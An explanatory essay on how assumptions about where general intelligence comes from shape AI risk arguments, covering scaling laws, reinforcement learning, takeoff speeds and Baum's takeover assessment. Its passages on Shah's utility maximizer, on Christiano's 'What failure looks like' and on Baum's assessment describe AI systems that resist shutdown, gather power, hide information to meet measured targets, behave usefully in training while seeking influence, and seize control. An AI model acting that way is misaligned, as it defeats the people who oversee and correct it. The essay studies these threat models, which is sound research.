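# How assumptions about the source of general intelligence shape AI risk arguments

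## What a risk argument assumes about how general intelligence is made

Many researchers argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Their arguments differ over what would go wrong and over how the dangerous machines would come to exist. Some writers expect today's language models to become dangerous as they grow. Others expect the danger to come from a new idea, from a loop in which AI improves AI, or from a large group of limited programs that can jointly do what none can do alone. Writers often do not state which route they assume, though it affects how fast the danger would arrive, who could bring it about and what might prevent it.

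Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than people, or than large human organisations, across almost all cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives rough performance levels for both. At its AGI level, a system performs as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. At its ASI level, a system reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. These levels are far apart, and a system that matched human experts in every field would fall between them.

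Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers adjusted during training. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, which makes a system's behaviour more or less likely depending on the reward its results receive. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. Developers then add scaffolding to the finished model, which is software that gives it tools, memory, a working loop or other agents to work with.

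In risk arguments, misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Takeoff can be fast or slow, and one project or many can lead it.

### Development models and risk models

A threat model is an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a slide deck by the safety researcher Rohin Shah, divides this account into a development model, which covers how we get AGI, and a risk model, which covers how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe. *Threat Models (AI)*, a page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this literature appears, quotes this division as the ideal form of a threat model.

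Shah's cases show what happens when an argument lacks either a risk model or a development model. One case is the "utility maximizer", an imagined machine that picks whichever plan scores highest on some fixed measure of value. For most measures, a plan scores better if the machine stays switched on, gathers resources and gains power, so the machine ends up competing with people for control. This risk model is detailed enough to suggest remedies. Designers could make the machine settle for good-enough plans, penalise it for large side effects, or have it learn the right measure from human behaviour. But the model doesn't explain how anyone would come to build such a machine. Shah responds with a drawn shrug when asking how likely a real AGI is to fit the description, and remarks that there is no development model.

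"AGI from deep reinforcement learning" has the opposite gap. It specifies how developers would build AGI, by training a large neural network with reward, but not how the AGI would cause harm. Shah finds both this approach and language models plausible sources of AGI, but leaves the question of remedies open because nobody can look for a fix without first specifying what would go wrong.

Shah's own candidate, "bad generalization", includes both an account of how AGI arises and an account of how it goes wrong. Neural networks trained on diverse tasks develop general skills, which Shah thinks is more likely than not how AGI will arise. The world then changes, for instance because of a pandemic, and the system uses its general reasoning to adapt. It continues to have a large effect but no longer does what people want. Shah's remedies include training on the right objective, searching for bad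 generalization with deliberately hard cases, and inspecting the network to check that it learned the right concepts. These all assume a trained network that somebody can retrain or inspect. If general capability came instead from thousands of separately owned programs trading services, it would not be obvious where to apply many of these remedies.

Shah adds that the development model and the risk model must use the same notion of AGI. If the first ends with an excellent predictor of text and the second begins with a persistent long-range planner, each may be sound, but the argument is missing a step from the predictor to the planner. Shah did not think anyone had yet produced a compelling example of a complete threat model.

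### Four routes, and how they combine

A route, in what follows, is the assumed source of general intelligence: the ingredient without which AI would stay short of it.

In the scale-and-data route, existing kinds of learning system become general once developers supply enough compute, larger models and more data. This route includes ordinary engineering refinements. Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defended a version of it in a debate with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Brown argued that massive scaling of simple next-word prediction produces a complexity that people perceive as understanding.

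The architectural insight route assumes that existing designs lack something that no affordable amount of scale can supply, so general intelligence requires a new idea about how to build a learning or thinking system. LeCun holds this view. Brown University (2026) reports that he proposes "world models", systems that learn from video, audio and other noisy data to predict what the world will be like after an action, and can therefore plan. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to pursue the idea.

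Recursive self-improvement requires less from human designers at the outset. People build a system that is good enough at AI research to help build a better one, and repeating this process produces general intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers takes it as a starting point in *The Singularity*. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine would surpass humans at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can. His version starts with a machine already beyond human level, but a route to AGI has to start earlier, with a system that is strong at AI research and still weak at much else.

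With agent scaffolding, general intelligence would come from how agents are organized. An automated company, for example, might use one agent to plan, another to write software and a third to check the results, with shared records and access to outside tools. None of these agents could run the company alone. A network of agents with general capability that no single member has is called patchwork AGI.

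Genewein and colleagues set out four pathways that resemble these routes closely. Their subject, however, is the step after AGI.

| Assumed route to AGI | Nearest pathway from AGI to ASI | Main uncertainty on that pathway, per Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and data | Scaling compute, models and data | How added scale turns into capability: smoothly or in jumps, with or without diminishing returns |
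| Architectural insight | Algorithmic paradigm shift | Technological discoveries are highly unpredictable, and new designs may bring new bottlenecks |
| Recursive self-improvement | Recursive (self-)improvement | No historical precedent for forecasters to fit; growth could explode, taper off early or do anything in between |
| Agent scaffolding | ASI through group agents | Researchers understand little about how abilities emerge in large systems of interacting agents |

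The same mechanisms and uncertainties apply to the earlier step, from current systems to AGI, but the mechanisms are weaker there. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to ASI. But if a system cannot learn from its own experience, a billion copies of it may still lack that ability. Their group agents have AGIs as members, whereas patchwork AGI has to come from members that fall short of AGI. An AGI can do AI research more or less by definition, while a research loop that starts before AGI works only if systems become skilled at research before they become skilled at everything else.

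On the earlier step, they see a relatively broad consensus that today's recipe is insufficient for AGI. The missing ingredients they name include longer memory, learning that continues after training, and robust decision-making. They class most work on these gaps as "evolutions" of the current approach and reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures. So two people can agree that continual learning is missing, while one assumes an add-on will supply it and the other assumes it will take a redesign.

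The pathways are also not exclusive. Genewein and colleagues expect progress on several at once, with gains on one boosting the others. Some systems would be hard to assign to a single pathway. For example, a language model could write training code in a loop. In each round, the model reads the current code and proposes a change, and a surrounding program trains a small test model with that change and returns the score. The best changes go into the next large model, which then takes over proposing changes. The model's coding skill came from pretraining at scale, while the loop and the ability to launch experiments are scaffolding. Since each model helps build its successor, this is also recursive self-improvement, and one of the proposed changes might be an architectural insight.

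We can tell which route an argument about this system relies on by removing the ingredients one at a time. If human engineers would have found the same changes a year later, the gain comes from scale and the loop only makes it happen sooner. If the changes come faster than people could find them, and each one brings the next sooner, the gain comes from the loop. If nearly all of the gain comes from one proposal that makes the old design obsolete, the insight matters most, whether a person or a machine had it. Weak forms of such loops already exist. Genewein and colleagues cite automated searches for network designs, AI-assisted chip design and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model guides a search for better algorithms. Few threat models will therefore involve only one route, so it is useful to ask which ingredient each one requires.

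### Five questions for every route

The routes matter to risk because they suggest different answers to five questions.

1. How sudden is the change? A society that has decades to adjust can correct mistakes that would be fatal in a month.
2. How many actors can bring it about? If general intelligence takes vast data centres, a handful of companies and states can build it. If it takes one idea that fits in a short paper, the number could be far larger, or for a while it could be one.
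3. How much warning is there? Of their four pathways, Genewein and colleagues single out scaling as the only one where forecasters can fit models to historical data. They consider true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict.
4. Where do the system's aims come from? They might come from human text, from a reward, from a designer's explicit specification or from the incentives among many agents.
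5. Is the dangerous thing one system or many? Developers can retrain or switch off a single model. An economy of agents has no such switch, and harm might come from it even when every member behaves as intended.

Assumptions about how general intelligence is made tend to be linked. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine" whose holders expect the first state or company with artificial superintelligence to overpower all others. That prediction relies heavily on AI automating AI research. Progress would then depend on the best available AI, so a small lead would widen by itself and rivals would never catch up. If progress instead comes from steady scaling on widely available hardware, there is much less reason to expect a single winner.

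### What a route leaves open

People who agree that large language models will not lead to general intelligence can still disagree about when it will arrive, since a missing piece may take two years to find or forty. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and LeCun both said at Davos in January 2026 that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reports, but they are much further apart on timing. Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" AGI, yet later that year, at Google's developer conference, he thought AGI possible within five years, according to the technology news site The Decoder. LeCun has called people who predict AGI in a year or two "completely delusional".

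The expected route to general intelligence also does not settle how hard alignment is. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with an "extinction doctrine", whose holders expect humanity to lose control of ASI. Both camps largely share a picture of development, including automated AI research, but disagree about whether anyone will find a way to control the result in time. Similarly, many people who share Shah's expectation that AGI will come from trained neural networks think catastrophic misalignment is likely unless developers make a massive effort to prevent it. Shah, now head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in 2026 that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that this happens by default. He and they disagree about what training does to a system's aims.

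### How the academic literature treats its assumptions

If the development model matters this much, academic work on existential risk should ideally spell it out. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed this literature in *AI going rogue?*. They searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 items. After removing 45 duplicates, they screened the abstracts of the remaining 188, kept 110 for closer study and then discarded 29 as off-topic, which left 81 papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper using a shared coding sheet. They asked how the papers define AI and tie it to existential risk, how they treat time and probability, and which material, economic and social conditions they discuss.

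They found AGI and the paths towards it ill-defined. Many papers measured AI by comparing it with people, often through games and benchmarks, and a large share made the danger depend on consciousness, sentience or autonomy without showing how a machine would acquire them. Numerical estimates were common. One paper set out to show that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving within a few years. Almost no paper discussed chips, energy, investment or ownership. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that resource limits and falling research productivity undercut the growth that a self-improvement loop requires.

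In Shah's terms, these are mostly risk models without a development model. The review only partly supports that reading. Bareis and colleagues report their findings as "many", "some" or "almost no" papers, without counts, and their tone is hostile, as when they detect an "almost messianic confidence" in parts of the literature. They also acknowledge that two databases do not hold every scientific view. This limitation is serious here because much of the work on development models has appeared on forums, in company reports and in slides like Shah's. Nor did they sort papers by the route to AGI. They credit Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky jointly with the view that advanced AI depends on an unprecedented concept, though Hanson took the other side in his debate with Yudkowsky. The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed authors seldom state how AGI would come about, but weaker evidence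 that nobody has a worked-out view.

### Whether "general intelligence" names anything

Some critics argue that AGI is impossible to build, not just ill-defined, because "general intelligence" doesn't refer to anything that anyone could produce. LeCun said on a podcast in late 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only have the illusion of being general. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, similarly presents AGI as an illusion that distracts from the real work of digital governance.

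*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun et al., 2026) makes the full case against two ways of defining AGI. It rejects definitions that take human abilities as the standard as inconsistent, because it argues that those abilities are not general. Evolution fitted humans to the tasks that mattered for survival, and we don't notice the tasks we are bad at because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. In chess, for example, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant only in comparison with other people, and programs that are not especially hard to write play far better. The paper also rejects definitions that cover every possible task, as infeasible. It cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which no single learning algorithm is best for every problem, and adds that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for any one of them.

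The best-known definition of the all-embracing kind comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who score an agent π by its performance across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over environments μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. This measure is little affected by the theorem, because the theorem treats all problems alike and Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight. The objection about finite resources does apply. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, concede that no computer can calculate the score or run the agent that maximises it. They use the measure as loose theoretical grounding and define AGI by comparison with the median person instead.

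Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Any finite system has to specialise to some degree, he wrote, but a brain is general in the sense that its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that the same brains that play chess imperfectly also invented chess, science and the 747. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough time or memory, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They seem right about this, since an ordinary laptop is also an approximate universal computer, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. The invention of chess and aircraft is a stronger argument for Hassabis's view, because it concerns what people have actually learned, and evolution did not prepare anyone for aeronautics.

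*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) instead grants the premise that humans are not general, and concludes that a true AGI would do things no human ever could, which makes the prospect more worrying. When pressed at a 2009 talk on how to measure intelligence, Chalmers replied that the argument for an intelligence explosion needs only some quantity "G" that goes together with a set of cognitive capacities. The blog Rationally Speaking (2009) objected, with some justice, that Chalmers had not specified G, the capacities, or the link between them.

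Defining the dangerous system by a list of its abilities avoids most of this trouble. One author in the corpus of Bareis and colleagues describes it as superior to humans in some strategically important fields, such as planning, persuasion and hacking, and fairly competent in many others. Such a system would be just as dangerous whether or not it counted as "general". Goldfeder and colleagues themselves hold that an intelligence need not be general to be extremely useful, and they propose replacing the goal of AGI with AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. An argument about the risks of AGI could be applied to that kind of AI with few other changes.

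The objection seriously weakens arguments that treat intelligence as a single quantity, with a threshold at the human level that a machine crosses in every ability at once. Genewein and colleagues expect that by the time a system reaches the human median on most tasks, it will already be superhuman on many. If abilities develop separately, planning may arrive years after programming, or before it. Anyone who predicts that all the dangerous abilities will appear together needs a reason why the assumed route to general intelligence would produce them together.

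## Scale and data as the route to general intelligence

Dangerous abilities might arrive together if they all come from the same training. A language model learns grammar, chemistry and the rules of chess from the single task of predicting text, and it tends to get better at all of them as its size and training data grow. The strong form of the scale-and-data view is that known methods plus more compute and data will produce general intelligence. The weak form is that scale supplies most of the progress, but developers will also have to add something, such as better memory or a new stage of training. Much of the evidence fits both forms. A long run of gains from larger models shows that scale matters a great deal, but not whether anything else is needed.

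### Sutton and Branwen

The historical argument comes from Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Over seventy years, researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, did better for a while, and then lost to simpler methods that used more computation. In 1997 a chess program built on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton's explanation is that researchers design for the computing budget they have, and on a fixed budget human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually do better.

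Sutton names two such methods, search and learning. Both are broad classes, and he does not say that anyone has found the right search or learning algorithm. A new learning algorithm that made far better use of compute would confirm the bitter lesson but would also be an architectural insight. The essay therefore supports the weak form better than the strong one.

The writer Gwern Branwen set out the strong form in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which made it 117 times larger than its predecessor. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to. Branwen's claim is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks on more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge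 because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. (Branwen uses "weak scaling hypothesis" for something else: the view, ascribed to DeepMind, that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, after which each piece will scale.)

Branwen explains why predicting text should produce intelligence by tracing what a model learns as its prediction error falls. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits of information to identify each character. Learning which letters are common cuts this to about 5 bits, and learning vocabulary, grammar and word associations cuts it to about 2. Somewhere between 1 and 2 bits, the model writes sentences that sound human. People doing the same task reach roughly 0.7. The remaining gap consists of hard cases, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can still speak. These cases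 are rare, so getting them right hardly changes the average error. In one of Branwen's examples, a model that always gets a pronoun right gains less than 0.02 bits per character over a model that guesses.

Branwen did not find this argument convincing before GPT-3, because getting from surface patterns to reasoning might have required more text than exists or impossibly large networks. Branwen was persuaded when the larger model worked. A 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, concluded that the hypothesis was holding up.

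### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the best-known formula for how prediction improves with scale. They trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the penalty for limited network size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training text. A and B set how large these penalties are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations.

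The formula was meant to settle how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Earlier work had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and outperformed it on a wide range of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows algebraically that equal growth follows whenever α and β are about equal, as they are in practice.

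The published constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. It gives a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla and about 1.89 for a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

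| | Chinchilla | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.97 | 1.89 |

Using a hundred times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by about 4%. (The original constants give a fall from 1.92 to 1.81, about 6%.) Chinchilla's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent, on average, to a choice among 7.2 equally likely options, and the larger model's to a choice among 6.6. Most of the loss is E, which no model can remove, but the avoidable part falls by more than half.

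Neither formulation predicts what the larger model could do. The loss is an average over trillions of tokens, most of them easy, and a very important skill may affect very few of them. The average can also fall smoothly even if thousands of separate skills each appear suddenly, at different model sizes. Branwen asked what abilities the next fall in loss would bring and answered "I don't know", adding that nobody else seemed to know either. A sceptical forum post, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, predicted that larger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The equation fits that forecast as well as it fits Branwen's, and it was the models' later record in mathematics that proved the sceptic wrong.

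The law is now mostly of historical interest. It is a weaker forecasting tool than it once seemed. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used it to predict the loss of large runs from small ones, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. Developers have also stopped aiming for the lowest loss for a given training budget, which is what the law's rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter gives. A company that serves a model to millions of users also has to pay to run it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers deliberately train small models, which are cheap to use, on far more text than the rule advises.

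### Scaling moves to reinforcement learning and run time

Since 2024 much of the growth has come after pretraining. Developers give a model problems, often in mathematics or programming, let it write out many attempts and reward the ones that succeed. The model learns to reason at length before it answers, so it also uses more compute at run time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites figures for the early growth in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of it (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), only 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, the compute for reinforcement learning rose more than tenfold. By 2026 the later stages of training rivalled pretraining in compute.

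Khatri and colleagues looked for a scaling law for this stage, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved, and found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

P = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

P₀ is the share solved at the start, P_max is the ceiling, C is the compute spent so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and k sets the curve's steepness. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

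Pretraining has no close equivalent to P_max, the ceiling that performance approaches as reinforcement learning continues with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Different methods have different ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that looked best with little compute looked worse with more. A larger model also raised the ceiling, so scaling the model and scaling reinforcement learning support each other. Still, more compute alone would not have raised the ceiling of an inferior method.

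*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that most training runs end long before performance visibly nears a ceiling, and that a simpler rule, an equal gain for every doubling of compute, fits them about as well as a curve that levels off. Forecasts from either rule were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less steady in coding and planning. That range is short compared with the tenfold growth in compute budgets between models.

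The shift sped up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, which gives models five attempts at unusual machine-learning tasks without outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

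This is awkward for the strong form. In 2020 the claim was mainly about pretraining, but much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning, a stage that the pretraining curves did not describe. Reinforcement learning is decades old, so one can fairly say that known methods were enough. But if "known methods" grows to include each new ingredient once it has worked, the strong form can never be proved wrong. To be testable, it would have to name the methods in advance.

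### Predictable progress, led by a few rich firms

Risk arguments that assume this route usually start from the premise that progress is fairly predictable. The inputs do grow steadily. According to Genewein and colleagues, computing power per dollar rises about 1.5 times a year and spending on hardware about 2.5 times, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Together, these make "effective compute" grow roughly tenfold a year. The algorithmic gains come mainly from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, which fits the premise of predictable progress.

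A model's abilities are harder to forecast than the inputs used to train it. Extending the 2023 trend in a straight line would have underestimated the models of 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that scaling reinforcement learning brought about two years of ordinary progress early, without total compute growing any faster. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of the budget. The evaluator METR's own figures for November 2026 did not yet show a slowdown. So if general intelligence comes from scale and data, regulators get reasonable notice of how large the next training runs will be, but much less notice of what the resulting models will be able to do.

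A second premise is that a handful of rich firms will lead, because few others can pay. Laws that single out models by their training compute depend on it. The premise holds well for pretraining at the frontier, but money matters less when firms disagree about what will work or when a method is new. Branwen remarked in 2020 that Google had the hardware, the budget and the people to build GPT-3, and lacked only the belief that scaling would work. A new method such as reinforcement learning may at first cost only a few per cent of a training budget, so firms further back can copy it quickly.

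### Weaker systems come first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) is the main defence of the third premise, that people will use weaker systems widely before anyone builds a dangerous one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds a very powerful one. In his view, that weaker system will already have transformed the economy and military power by the time the most powerful systems arrive. Scaling fits this argument well, since each model is a slightly worse version of the next, larger one, and selling it helps pay for its successor.

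According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano turned "slow takeoff" into a testable forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years, several times faster than the world economy has grown in living memory. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

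Opponents of this picture often point to chimpanzees. Human brains are only a few times larger and not very different in design, yet humans went to the moon, so these opponents argue that a small step in intelligence can make an enormous difference in power. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, whereas AI developers work hard to make every model as useful as they can. If somebody had been breeding chimpanzees for engineering, the step up to humans would have looked much less abrupt. I expect this reply to work for skills that developers can measure and sell, but less well for skills that nobody tries to improve until they appear.

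*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses simple arithmetic to show a problem with measuring takeoff by economic output. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI goes from matching all human output to producing three times as much. Four years before that point, AI produced only about 1% of what humans did. If human output is 1 unit, total output rises from 1.01 to 2 units over those four years, just short of a doubling. Christiano's test could therefore go either way even though AI improved at a steady rate.

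Gradual progress can still be quick. In Tom Davidson's compute-based model, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes it, AI goes from 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and clearly superhuman systems follow within another year. Weaker systems come before dangerous ones in this model, but a legislature might have time to pass only one major law in between.

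Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a catastrophe that could follow from such a takeoff. In the scenario's first half, training by trial and error is good at achieving easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crime and increasing profit, but much worse at making people safe or serving customers well. As automated systems take over more decisions, society gets better at hitting measurable targets, which drift away from what people wanted. Police systems reduce complaints by hiding information, and investors own shares that rise in value but have less and less influence over anything. People patch each problem for a while, until the systems become too complicated for them to understand, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

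In the second half, some of the trained systems seek influence for its own sake. Training would not remove them, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They behave usefully until a shock such as a war or cyberattack makes many automated systems fail at once, when people can no longer manage without those systems.

Christiano says that both halves of his account need AI to be spread throughout the economy before the disaster. He adds that faster progress makes broad deployment less likely, in which case the same basic problems would play out inside one laboratory. The account depends less on language models than its date might suggest. Its first half describes trial and error against a measurable target, which is how reinforcement learning works, so the shift toward reinforcement learning in training since 2024 has made that half more relevant. Wide use of weaker systems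 does not guarantee a useful warning. Christiano notes that if people fix every small failure promptly, they may see no medium-sized ones before a failure they cannot recover from.

### Baum's assessment of 2024

*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) applies takeover arguments to real language models. Baum took from earlier literature six capabilities that a system might need to seize control: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. A seventh characteristic, dangerous goals, determines whether the system would use them catastrophically. Baum defines the risk as the probability that the system could take over, multiplied by the probability that a catastrophic takeover follows if it could.

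Baum found some sign of all six capabilities in the models of the time, but large gaps in most. Planning was the weakest, and GPT-4 struggled to write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order, even after a hint about the pattern. Models were useful tools for human hackers and chemists but did not run operations or research programmes by themselves. Baum judged the chance of takeover by those models to be low, perhaps very low. Future models would probably be limited too, Baum thought, because deep learning seemed to have fundamental limits. But experts disagreed about those limits and earlier models had surprised people, so Baum advised governments to monitor the six capabilities and prepare stronger measures in case they grew.

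AI capabilities have grown since Baum's assessment. Genewein and colleagues list feats from 2026 that include an AI system finding, confirming and drafting patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These go well beyond the hacking and planning that Baum could observe. They don't establish that a system could take over, since people chose the tasks and nobody was trying to stop the systems, and they provide little evidence about goals. Baum's method has held up better than the conclusion, which was reassuring mostly because of gaps in capability. For hacking and technical work, that reassurance no longer holds.

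### Cheap expertise

A fourth premise is about the misuse of AI, which requires neither AGI nor misalignment. Some harmful acts are rare partly because few of the people who would commit them have the skill, and language models can make people more skilled. Baum cites studies in which language models helped less-skilled workers most, and separately mentions models that provided information for making narcotics and chemical weapons. Language models could narrow the gap between novices and experts in crime as they do in office work.

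On the scale route, the price of a given level of ability falls over time. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on standard tests has fallen by a factor of five to thirteen each year since 2023. At a tenfold annual fall, a task that costs a million dollars today would cost a thousand dollars in three years. A firm that withholds its strongest model from the public therefore only delays the spread of that model's abilities, unless something stops other developers from reaching the same level.

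Several things weaken the argument that cheap access to knowledge leads to disaster. A weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and cheaper models don't make these cheaper. Defenders get the same tools, and in cybersecurity, for example, having the newest model may matter more than the falling price of last year's. Genewein and colleagues expect both attackers and defenders to increase their use sharply. The danger is greatest where an attack needs mainly knowledge and the defence takes years to build, as with a new pathogen and a vaccine. In such cases, a three-year delay might help a great deal.

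### Running out of human text

Critics have long objected that the data will run out. By the Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as much text, and people do not write ten times as much every few years. Baum quotes a 2022 projection that developers would use up high-quality text by 2026 and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. That projection is old, but the equation shows why limited data is a problem. If the data stays at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens while the model grows without limit, the penalty for size shrinks to nothing, but the penalty for data stays at 0.075, so the loss can never fall below 1.89. An infinitely large model would do no better than the one in the table with 700 billion parameters and ten times the text.

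The usual reply is that models can make their own data. Genewein and colleagues think that training on self-generated experience, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome the data shortage relatively smoothly. Reinforcement learning already works this way. In the mathematics runs of Khatri and colleagues, the model repeatedly attempted only about 53,000 problems and learned from its own solutions. Baum describes an earlier experiment in which language models wrote a million programming puzzles with solutions and improved by training on them.

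The quality of such data depends on how reliably it can be checked. A computer can run a program or verify a proof, but it can't grade an essay on foreign policy as reliably, and a model that trains on its own unchecked writing may reinforce its mistakes. Baum also worries that models trained on synthetic text might drift away from human language or human values. The objection therefore succeeds against pretraining on human text alone, but only partly against the wider scale-and-data route, where the scarce resource becomes tasks that can be graded reliably. Such tasks are plentiful in some fields and almost absent in others.

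### Whether imitation has a ceiling

The other objection is that a system trained to imitate people cannot go beyond what people know. Sutton's view gives this some support. He wanted AI agents that can make discoveries, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a model of human text looks like the second kind.

Training a model purely to imitate human writing doesn't necessarily limit it to human ability. No human author has read everything, and a model that has learned from specialists in every field might combine results that no single person has considered together. Reinforcement learning further weakens the case for such a limit, because it rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble what a person would have written. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself.

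Mathematical results from 2026 show that AI systems as people now build them can do more than imitate. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. Nobody had written down a proof before, so Claude had none to imitate. Genewein and colleagues list other results from the same year, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, which OpenAI obtained with about 10,000 agents, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing.

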